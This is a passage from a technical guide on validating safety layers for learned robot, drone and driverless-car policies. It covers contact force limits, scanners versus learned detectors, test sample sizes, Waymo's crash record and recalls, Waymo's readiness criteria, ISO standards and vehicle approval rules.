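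The test used a pre-programmed pick-and-place task, without a learned policy. In simulations lasting 15,000 s, the arm completed 41 laps under the older rule and 994 with the barrier function and the freedom to swerve around the person. A second version limited how far the arm could leave its path and reduced the average deviation by 63%.

The barrier function's guarantee now depends on the person's measured acceleration as well as their position. If someone stands still and then lunges, the prediction can be wrong, and the fixed 0.25 m margin has to cover the error.

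### When contact is allowed

If a person and an arm work on the same part, a separation rule would keep the arm stationary most of the time. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the alternative, power and force limiting, which permits contact as long as the energy transferred is too low to cause injury. If F is the largest permitted force on a part of the body and k is that part's stiffness, the limit on the relative speed works out as

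v_max = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h,

where m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

For example, with a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, and effective masses of 10 kg for the arm and 40 kg for a person's trunk, the arm may move at up to 0.31 m/s. If it picks up a 5 kg load, the limit falls to 0.27 m/s.

The held object can also matter because the calculation assumes blunt contact, so it does not apply when the arm is holding a knife. The term "collaborative robot" does not appear in ISO 10218-2, because engineers can validate only a whole application, which includes the workpiece as well as the arm. This makes a general-purpose policy hard to validate, since it may pick up any object named in its instructions. Tests with foam blocks do not show that a robot is safe with scissors, so the safety layer should prevent the arm from grasping objects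 outside the tested range while people are near.

### Certified scanners and learned detectors

Factories usually measure the distance to people with a safety laser scanner, not a learned detector. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A horizontally mounted scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are clear, slows in proportion to how far someone has entered the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the warning field ends 2.2 m from the robot and the protective field ends at 1.2 m, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.7 m away.

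| | Certified safety scanner | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it reports | Anything solid in a flat slice of space | People and objects, often with body parts and direction of movement |
| Reaction time | A fixed maximum that the manufacturer states | Variable, so the team has to find the worst case |
| Evidence | Certified limits on dangerous faults, and tests with standard objects | Error rates on test data that may not match the workplace |
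| Typical weakness | A trolley stops the robot as surely as a person does, and an arm reaching over the slice goes unnoticed | It can miss a person in unusual clothing or posture |

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a to e. Level d allows less than one dangerous fault per million hours on average. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, by the scanner maker SICK, the old robot standard often required level d for everything, while the new one sets the level for each function according to the risk. A learned detector that processes ten images a second would process 36 billion in a million hours. No test set is close to that size, so a team can't establish a comparable failure rate by counting misses.

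For now, it makes sense to let the scanner protect people and use the learned detector for everything else. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes one such setup, in which a camera system tracks where people stand and walk over time, and software uses this record to propose better field boundaries and speeds. If the camera misses somebody, the layout may be inefficient, but the scanner will still stop the robot. This holds only if the separation formula, and not the record of where people usually walk, sets the minimum size of the protective field.

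The distinction between the two kinds of sensor may disappear. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to sell systems with certified real-time tracking of people, following a technical specification from 2022. In their experiments, they combined a learned tracker, which finds 18 points on the body, with a radar-camera sensor that checked the person's position.

### Robots that walk or drive around

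A fixed scanner suits an arm that stays in one place. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of moving an arm around on a mobile platform, and it excludes places open to the public. BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024), the British edition of ISO 13855, adds a calculation for mobile machines that people might approach from any direction. ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which lacks this calculation.

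Humanoid robots are harder, because nobody can say exactly how long they take to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid that works behind a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when a person breaks any of them. The required distance between the curtain and the robot is the person's speed multiplied by the total stopping time, plus an allowance for the spacing of the beams. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, every extra 0.1 s of stopping time adds 16 cm to that distance.

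A humanoid's stopping time depends on its learned balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the light curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The paper therefore uses the longest stopping time measured, limits where and how fast the robot may walk, and does not present the resulting distance as certified. The fallback is the weakest part of this system because the robot's response to the curtain, unlike the curtain itself, cannot be certified.

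### Drones: correcting the action or the observation

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies delivery drones whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator. About 65 drones fly along routes that cross and merge, and they should stay at least 100 m apart. Once a second, each drone slows down or speeds up by 2.57 m/s, or holds its speed. The drones cannot stop, because the slowest permitted speed is 7.5 m/s. Slowing to that speed from a 20 m/s cruise takes about 5 s.

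These drones broadcast positions they get from satellite navigation instead of using an object detector. Tall buildings or deliberate interference can make those positions wrong. Zongo and Wei simulated errors of up to 60 m in each coordinate and 2 m/s in speed, always in the direction that hid the danger. These errors have a known bound, as a detector's position errors do.

They compared two filters. Both first use the reported positions and an assumed error bound to calculate the most dangerous traffic situation that could have produced those reports. The action filter then checks the policy's action against a barrier function in that situation and replaces the action if it fails the check. The observation filter instead gives that situation to the policy as its input and carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

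With the unfiltered policy, two drones came within 100 m of each other 0.24 times per episode, averaged over different levels of interference. The observation filter reduced this to 0.02, while the action filter made no measurable difference. But when navigation was accurate, the observation filter raised the figure from 0.02 to 0.08, because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist.

Zongo and Wei think the action filter failed because its barrier function covers only the next second. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that take many seconds to resolve a conflict, and the filter interrupted them. They do not conclude that action filters are ineffective in general. Theirs used a hand-designed function, had only three actions to choose from, and guarded a policy that had trained without it. A function that covers one second is also a poor choice for a drone that takes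 5 s to slow down. One that included the slowing time, as the stopping-distance function does for the car, might have done better.

The observation filter offers no guarantee of its own, because safety depends on how the policy reacts to the altered input, whereas an action filter with a valid barrier function works with any policy. Designers could use both, filtering the policy's observations and then checking its action, but Zongo and Wei did not test that combination. Neither filter would help with an aircraft that broadcasts no position.

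## Gathering the evidence for a decision to deploy

Before a machine operates without a person ready to take over, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo (2023) bases its safety case on the "absence of unreasonable risk", a widely accepted definition of safety.

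For a learned policy with a safety layer, the argument is a chain of six claims, and the proof protects the real machine only if all six hold:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule prevents the harm | Hazard analysis and proof | A harmful act that the rule allows, such as driving between cones into a closed lane |
| The model fits the machine | Measured braking, steering and payload limits | One stop longer than the model permits |
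| The detector meets its bound | Tests on independent objects in every condition of use | Misses, or errors larger than ε, above the claimed rate |
| The layer runs in time | The longest delay measured on the final computer under full load | One cycle slower than the latency in the rule |
| The fallback is safe | Trials and injected faults from many starting states | A stop that leaves someone under the car or blocks an ambulance |
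| The machine stays within its conditions of use | Tests that it recognises smoke, ice or a closed road in time | A machine that carries on into conditions nobody tested |

A team should fill in the last column before it starts testing, because after months of work a bad result is easy to explain away. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes one precaution at Waymo, which is to have the safety case written by people who did not design or run the tests.

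### Hazard analysis and proof

A proof covers only the harms that somebody has listed, so hazard analysis comes first. The team works out what could go wrong with each component and manoeuvre, including when nothing is broken. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in fog even though it is working as designed.

A team cannot prove that its list of hazards is complete, but it can estimate how often it will meet new ones. Suppose it has logged 2,000 hazardous encounters, and 60 kinds of hazard appeared exactly once. By a standard estimate, the next hazardous encounter has a 60/2,000, or 3%, chance of involving a new kind of hazard. Similarly, Favarò and colleagues use the rate at which new high-injury scenarios appear as a sign of how much remains unknown.

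The proof then covers every sequence of actions, which no amount of testing can do. But it applies to a formula rather than to the code the machine runs. If the code confused metres with feet, the car would be unsafe even though the proof was correct. The team should therefore run the final code on millions of random states, many of them close to the rule's boundary, and compare each decision with the formula.

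### How many detector tests are enough

Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian independently with probability p. The chance that it finds all of n pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the team needs enough pedestrians that a detector with a miss rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

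A miss rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Each miss raises the requirement:

| Misses seen | Encounters needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The team has to choose the number of encounters in advance, because if it keeps testing until the result looks good, the true confidence is lower than 95%. If it retrains the detector after a miss, it has to restart the count with pedestrians the detector has not seen.

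The 30,000 must also be separate encounters, not frames, and include enough encounters in each difficult condition. If 2% involve half-hidden pedestrians at night, there are only 600 of these, and detecting the pedestrian in all 600 supports only the claim that the miss rate in that condition is below 1 in 200.

Testing a detector on recordings cannot show what happens once the machine reacts to the detector's output. That requires a closed-loop test, in which each action changes what the sensors record next.

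### Closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the policy, detector and safety layer run together, so the team can count collisions as well as missed detections. Even if all 1,600 simulated robot-arm runs in the published AEGIS test had been free of collisions, the same arithmetic would have supported only a claim that the collision rate was below 0.19%. An arm that does 500 tasks a day could still hit something almost daily.

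A team can easily do a million simulated runs. This reduces the random error in the estimated failure rate, but not the error caused by differences between the simulator and the real world. Suppose the simulator leaves out situations that make up 1% of real encounters, and the machine fails in a tenth of them. Its failure rate in real encounters will then be at least 1 in 1,000, however many simulated runs it has passed.

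The team therefore has to test the simulator as well. A good way is to predict the results of a set of real trials before running them, for example by giving a range for the smallest gap to the obstacle in each trial. If the ranges are meant to contain the measured gap 95% of the time and only 40 of 50 do, the simulator's predictions are overconfident. The team should also compare the simulated detector's errors with real ones, including how long missed detections last.

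Simulation can also replay known accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers involved with its own driving software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it doesn't cover situations that only a driverless car would get into.

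### Fault injection and closed-course trials

In fault injection, the team deliberately introduces faults, such as deleting a van from the object list, freezing a camera image, delaying a message or halving the braking force. It then measures how quickly the machine detects the fault and where it ends up. Timing matters because a frozen image that is harmless in a car park is dangerous just before a crossing. Testing 20 faults one at a time, at ten moments in each of 15 scenes, takes 3,000 runs. Testing every pair of different faults at the same moments and in the same scenes would take 28,500.

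These runs test the fallback and the watchdogs. They don't measure how often the faults occur, and they leave out any fault nobody thought of.

A closed course adds real tyres, brakes, sensors and delays. Trials are slow, so there are few of them, and 60 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5%. A dummy on a rail also moves more predictably than a child. The trials are mainly useful for measuring the quantities in the safety rule and checking the simulator.

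### From silent running to limited release

Next, the whole system can run without controlling the vehicle while a person drives, recording what it would have done. The recording shows needless braking and also helps find missed detections, because software can work backwards through it. If a stationary pedestrian was plainly visible at 10 m, she was probably also there at 30 m, even if the system didn't detect her then.

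Running the policy silently while a human drives gives little evidence of how the policy itself would drive. Once the policy would have steered differently from the driver, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. A careful driver also keeps the car out of many situations that the policy might have driven into.

The remaining evidence has to come from letting the machine act, first with a safety driver and then in a limited release. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) reports that the main protection in prototype demonstrations is usually a person who can take control. Once that person leaves, safety depends more on the limits on where and how much the machine drives.

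A mileage cap limits the harm if the predictions are wrong. Suppose simulation predicts at most four injury crashes per million miles, close to the human rate in Waymo's cities. A cap of 250,000 miles then keeps the expected number of injury crashes before the next review to at most one. But 250,000 miles without an injury crash would be evidence only that the rate is below 12 per million miles. A first stage can reveal a serious fault, but it is far too short to show that the injury rate is low.

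### Why component figures cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the failure rates from these tests gives the rate for the whole system only if the failures are independent. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1 of 100 encounters and the detector misses 1 object in 1,000. Multiplying gives one unprotected dangerous action in 100,000 encounters. But darkness may cause both to fail in the same encounter. If the policy proposes a dangerous action in half of the encounters where the detector misses, the true rate is 1 in 2,000, fifty times as high.

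The figures often have different units too. A detector's miss rate is per object, a brake's fault rate is per hour and a simulator's collision rate is per episode. Converting them requires knowing how many objects the machine meets in an hour, which differs between a motorway and a school street. The parts also change one another's operating conditions. When a safety layer intervenes, it takes the machine to places where nobody measured the detector's performance.

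If the team supports six claims at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 30%. To have 95% confidence in all six together, the team needs about 99.2% confidence in each, which raises the number of encounters required from 30,000 to roughly 48,000.

Favarò and colleagues accept that nobody can yet add up all the risks of such a system. A team can still measure the combinations that matter most by testing the parts together, especially in scenes where one part has already failed.

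### The 275 million miles

An alternative to testing the components is to test the whole car by driving it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, concluded that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

Their best-known figure follows from the formula above. Human drivers in the US had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so

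n ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

all without a death. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their example of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need about 12.5 years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Proving an improvement takes longer than ruling out a worse rate. With the usual bell-curve approximation, the miles needed are

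n = r(1.645/(h − r))²,

where h is the human rate and r the car's. For a car that is 20% better, this comes to 5 billion miles, the RAND figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites. That paper objects that the bell curve is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car that is 80% better, the formula gives 78 million miles, over which one would expect only 0.17 deaths. Such a short record could not even show that the car is as good as a person, since that takes 275 million miles without a death.

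The fleets have grown. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, the total was a little over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

That does not mean Waymo has nearly passed the test. The miles have to be free of deaths, whoever is to blame, because the human rate counts every death. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a crash in January 2025 in which a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. The crash killed a person in one car, which was pushed into an empty Waymo. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles.

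The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison uses miles driven on city streets. Waymo thinks it has driven too little to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. The software also changes in much less than 16 months, so no single version has driven close to 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving could not provide this evidence before release, and developers still cannot get it that way for each new version.

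### Waymo's crash record

For injuries the evidence is much stronger. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which works out at about 183 instead of 1,024. These are some of the types:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
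| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe how they matched the vehicles, roads and places. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, so the adjustment for under-reporting cannot explain most of the reduction.

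Waymo vehicles had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, against an expected 58, a 95% reduction. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own study. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

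Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymos very rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. They were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, but the data are also compatible with no difference. How often a vehicle is rear-ended matters for a safety layer, because needless braking makes such crashes more likely.

The results vary by city, and in San Francisco they also vary by study. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes. The studies count different crashes, but their different comparison groups probably also contribute to the gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted the human crash rate towards the busy streets it serves.

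### What critics say about the comparison

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the figures mainly show the effect of automatic emergency braking, because the human fleet includes many old cars. But Waymo points out that such braking only roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. It could not produce a 96% reduction at junctions. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared 25 million Waymo miles with cars from 2018 to 2021 and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

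A better objection is that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Fewer people could be hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too.

A report from Hunter College in New York concluded the opposite, that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes is 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller replies that the crash at the red light is a third of the evidence. If the claim rests on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. The report also compares Waymo's cars with drivers in a different city, so it gives little reason to doubt the larger studies.

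Waymo's cars have very likely had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of street. Teoh and colleagues add that this alone does not make a deployment "safe".

### Why a good average did not rule out the recalls

The past year's recalls concerned flooded roads, school buses, police signals and closed lanes. A car can mishandle all of these and still have a low injury rate, because most mistakes don't injure anyone.

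Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a certain hazard once every 100,000 miles, always responds wrongly, and injures someone in one of every 1,000 mistakes. In 271 million miles, it would make about 2,700 dangerous mistakes but cause fewer than three injury crashes, so Waymo's reduction would still round to 82%.

The effect of new software is also hard to detect in the average. The miles from April to June 2026 are less than a fifth of the total. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Koopman makes this objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* to an earlier total of more than 100 million miles, most of which came from older versions. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool data from different versions, and that smaller samples would have less statistical power.

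The comparison leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane failures happened, and any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as a collision between two other cars caused by the Waymo stopping badly.

Near misses don't count either. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes an analysis by CNN of hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and passing within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated.

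The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to such lists with the question of whether driverless cars make strange mistakes more often than people make ordinary ones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the cars at all. It doesn't settle whether a company should keep letting its cars drive past school buses when it knows they make mistakes there. Koopman's standard for that decision is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. Where it is not, he wants the company to exclude the situation from the operational design domain until it has a working fix.

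Koopman supports his case with figures from Austin, where about 200 Waymos had received 24 school-bus violations. He estimates that roughly 1% of human drivers there had been caught. Comparing violations per car is unfair to Waymo, since a robotaxi drives much farther in a day than a private car. A rate per stopped school bus would be fairer, and would also have tested each fix better than a rate per mile.

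### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo does not rely on crash statistics to decide whether new software is ready. Favarò and colleagues, who work there, list twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable test |
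| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that others start, compared with a reference such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with people |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and needless slowing |
| Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios, and violations per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
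| High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause grave injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether the company resolves remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | New dangers after release, with the option of suspending service |

The owner of each method reports to a steering committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can limit the conditions of use, the pace of the rollout, the total mileage and the share driven in each city. No criterion outranks the others, but a single event can block a release and has done so.

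The list is sensible and includes the kinds of failure behind the recalls, but the paper gives no targets, so an outsider cannot tell how many school buses a new version had to pass correctly. The people who check the process are independent of those who run it, but they also work for Waymo. No criterion specifically covers the detector's error bound or the validation layer's response time. Those would presumably come under system safety and verification, and a reviewer of a system that relies on a proof would have to ask for them separately.

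### What to monitor after release

Injury crashes are too rare to give early warning. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, a fleet drives about 15 million miles for every ten injury crashes. If near misses are a hundred times as common, the fleet will have ten in about 150,000 miles, and a jump to 20 would stand out. The team has to define a near miss in advance, for example as any moment when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 5 m/s². It should also check periodically that near misses and crashes still rise and fall together.

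Interventions by the safety layer are more frequent still. A fleet that normally has four per 1,000 miles should have about 40 in a week of 10,000 miles, and chance alone will rarely push the count above 60. A fall in the count also needs an explanation, because the policy may have improved or the detector may be missing objects that used to trigger the layer.

Detectors get worse even when their software doesn't change, because lenses age and new kinds of scooter appear. A useful warning sign is the share of objects that the detector first reports when they are closer than the stopping distance. Disagreements with a second sensor also help reveal the decline, as does a monthly sample of hand-labeled recordings.

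For known weaknesses, the team should count encounters with the situations that cause failures instead of miles. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and its cars entered a closed zone again in November. To show with 95% confidence that a fix fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 construction zones, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 separate zones without an error. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the state's condition for lifting its ban, that Waymo demonstrate "effective corrective actions", which includes no numerical threshold. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, which is a reasonable way to collect those encounters.

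### Which changes need fresh evidence

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) makes the point that readiness is not a one-time event. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* names three triggers for a new review: software updates that affect safety, new areas and new vehicle platforms. For a system with a separate safety layer, a team can be more precise about what it has to repeat:

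| Change | Evidence that still stands | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained task policy | The proof, and detector tests on recordings | Closed-loop simulation, intervention rates and behaviour when the detector misses |
| Retrained detector, or a new threshold or chip | The proof | Miss rates, ε, timing and all closed-loop tests |
| New or moved sensor | The proof | Calibration, detector tests and common-cause analysis |
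| New tyres, brakes, gripper or payload | Detector tests, unless the part blocks a sensor | Braking strength, latency and the fallback |
| New city, season or type of road | The proof, if its assumptions still hold there | Hazard analysis, detector tests, fallback locations and limited release |
| Changed safety rule | Detector tests for the same objects | The proof, conflicts between rules and all closed-loop tests |

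Koopman suspects that the school-bus failures began with a major change in Waymo's software, a move towards end-to-end learning, though Waymo has not confirmed this. He told Streetsblog NYC (2026), "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems."

The easiest way to check whether an update has introduced problems is to run the old and new versions on the same scenes. Suppose the new version does better in 30 of 10,000 scenes, worse in 12, and the same in the rest. It is probably better overall, but someone should still examine all 12, because if they all involve school buses, the update is not ready.

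### A reviewer's checklist

1. What result would have stopped the release, and did the team write it down before testing?
2. Does every listed hazard have a rule, a test or a stated reason for accepting it? How often do new hazards still turn up?
3. Does the deployed code make the same decisions as the proved formula, including close to the boundary?
4. On which surfaces and with which loads did the team measure braking, and how worn were the parts?
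5. How many separate objects and places, not frames, support the miss rate in the *worst* permitted condition?
6. Does the calibration of ε count missed objects, or only those that the detector found?
7. What was the longest delay from sensor to actuator on the final computer under full load?
8. Does the fallback work after a collision, with a failed brake circuit and without a data connection? Where does the machine end up?
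9. How does the machine recognise that it is leaving its conditions of use, and can it still stop in time?
10. How many of the simulator's predictions did the real trials confirm?
11. If someone deletes an obstacle from the object list, how often does the policy avoid it unaided?
12. Which single event could disable both the main detector and its backup?
13. Which versions of the software and hardware produced each result, and what has changed since?
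14. Which observation would halt the fleet, who can give the order, and how long would it take?

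## Meeting the standards and the law

Standards describe good engineering practice, and companies can mostly choose whether to follow them. Laws and permits determine whether a machine may be sold or used on a road. The two overlap because regulators increasingly want a safety case, and developers build safety cases around standards.

Different standards apply depending on why a driverless car hits the stopped van. ISO 26262 covers a broken camera, and ISO 21448 covers a working detector that fails to recognise the van.

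### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including mistakes in software. The team lists the harmful events that a fault could cause and gives each one three ratings. Severity (1 to 3) is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure (1 to 4) is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability (1 to 3) is how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else to prevent the harm. The sum gives the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL:

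| Sum of the ratings | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D (strictest) |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | None beyond ordinary quality management |

Suppose a fault could prevent the car from braking for the van. A crash at 15 m/s can kill, so severity is 3. Cars meet stopped traffic all the time, so exposure is 4. There is no driver to step in, so controllability is 3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. If an attentive driver could nearly always brake in time, controllability would be 2 and the level would be C. Removing the driver therefore makes the requirements stricter, even if the rest of the car stays the same.

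The ratings leave out how likely the fault is, and the level then determines how unlikely the team must make it. For random hardware failures at level D, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out, so the level instead determines how thoroughly the team must specify, review and test it.

### Why the safety layer can carry the stricter level

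ISO 26262 lets a team split a level-D requirement between two independent parts. Both can meet level B, one can meet C and the other A, or one can meet D while the other needs only ordinary quality management. Under the last option, the safety layer must meet level D and the learned policy has no level to meet, provided the layer can prevent a crash whatever action the policy outputs.

This is a sensible division of work. The braking rule is one inequality with a few inputs, so engineers can trace every line of its code to a requirement and test every branch. They learn very little from applying the same methods to a neural network. A network runs almost the same lines of code for every image, so a test with a single image can cover nearly all of them. What the network has learned is stored in its parameters, and engineers don't write requirements for individual parameters.

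The division fails when the safety layer gets its object list from a learned detector. Level D applies to everything the layer needs to prevent the crash, from the sensor to the brakes. Nobody can develop a learned detector to that level by the usual methods, so the layer falls short even if the code for its braking rule is perfect. If the policy also uses the detector's list, the two parts aren't independent, and the team isn't allowed to split the requirement at all.

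A team can restore the division by measuring distances without a learned component, as in the lidar check described earlier. The level-D claim then covers only what that check can find, namely stationary obstacles above a certain height at limited speeds. Alternatively, the team can use two learned detectors and aim for level B in each. It would still have to find a way to show that a network meets level B and that the detectors fail independently. Independence is hard to show if both detectors learned from the same labelled scenes and may both miss the same person in a dark coat.

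### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, either because the design isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. The Uber crash in Tempe is a good example, because the one-second delay before braking was a deliberate design choice, not a fault as ISO 26262 defines it.

The team looks for triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Low sun or a pedestrian carrying a ladder might trigger a weakness in the detector, and an unfamiliar junction might trigger one in the policy. The safety layer can have weaknesses too, such as a rule that lets the car drive between cones into a closed lane. The team then sets a limit on the remaining risk and gathers evidence that the system stays within it. It has to test known dangerous situations and look for ones nobody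 has listed yet.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers the choice and labelling of data, training, testing, monitoring after release, and software tools. For the detector, much of this work was described earlier, including tests in every permitted condition and checks on the exported network. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no labelled images to inspect because its training data come from the simulator and the reward. A team should review and version both as carefully as a data set.

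These three standards deal mainly with systems and their parts. ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system, including its fallback and its operation after release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, lists subjects that the safety case must address and requires measurements that would reveal when one of the case's assumptions no longer holds. For a system with a safety layer, the detector's miss rate and the longest latency are obvious things to measure. UL 4600 sets no passing score for either, so the developer has to propose and defend a limit for each.

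### Approving a driverless vehicle

Rules for vehicles differ over whether anyone outside the company has to examine this evidence before release:

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | An approval authority examines the evidence | The manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports on them |
| US federal standards | In force, but written mainly for human drivers | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls |
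| California | New rules adopted, some still being phased in | The state reviews the safety case and issues permits in stages | Police can report traffic violations, and the state can restrict a permit |

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 treaty that leaves each member to bring the rules into its own law.

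UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, but the UN Regulation will take longer. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, still calls it a draft. It will become binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to the vehicle categories in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

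Both sets of rules cover the whole driving system. UN News reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the manufacturer must show it poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, and fit each vehicle with a data recorder. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds a safety case. In practice, a developer would have to use that case to explain how the detector, policy and safety layer together meet the required standard. The evidence would include a proof of the safety rule and the detector's error bound.

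The European Union already approves some driverless vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets procedures and technical specifications for fully automated vehicles. An authority approves the vehicles before they go on sale.

In the United States, which belongs to the 1998 treaty, manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks compliance, as Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these standards mainly assume a human driver. A company that adds a driverless system to an otherwise compliant car therefore needs no federal approval for its detector, policy or safety layer. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, as it has done repeatedly.

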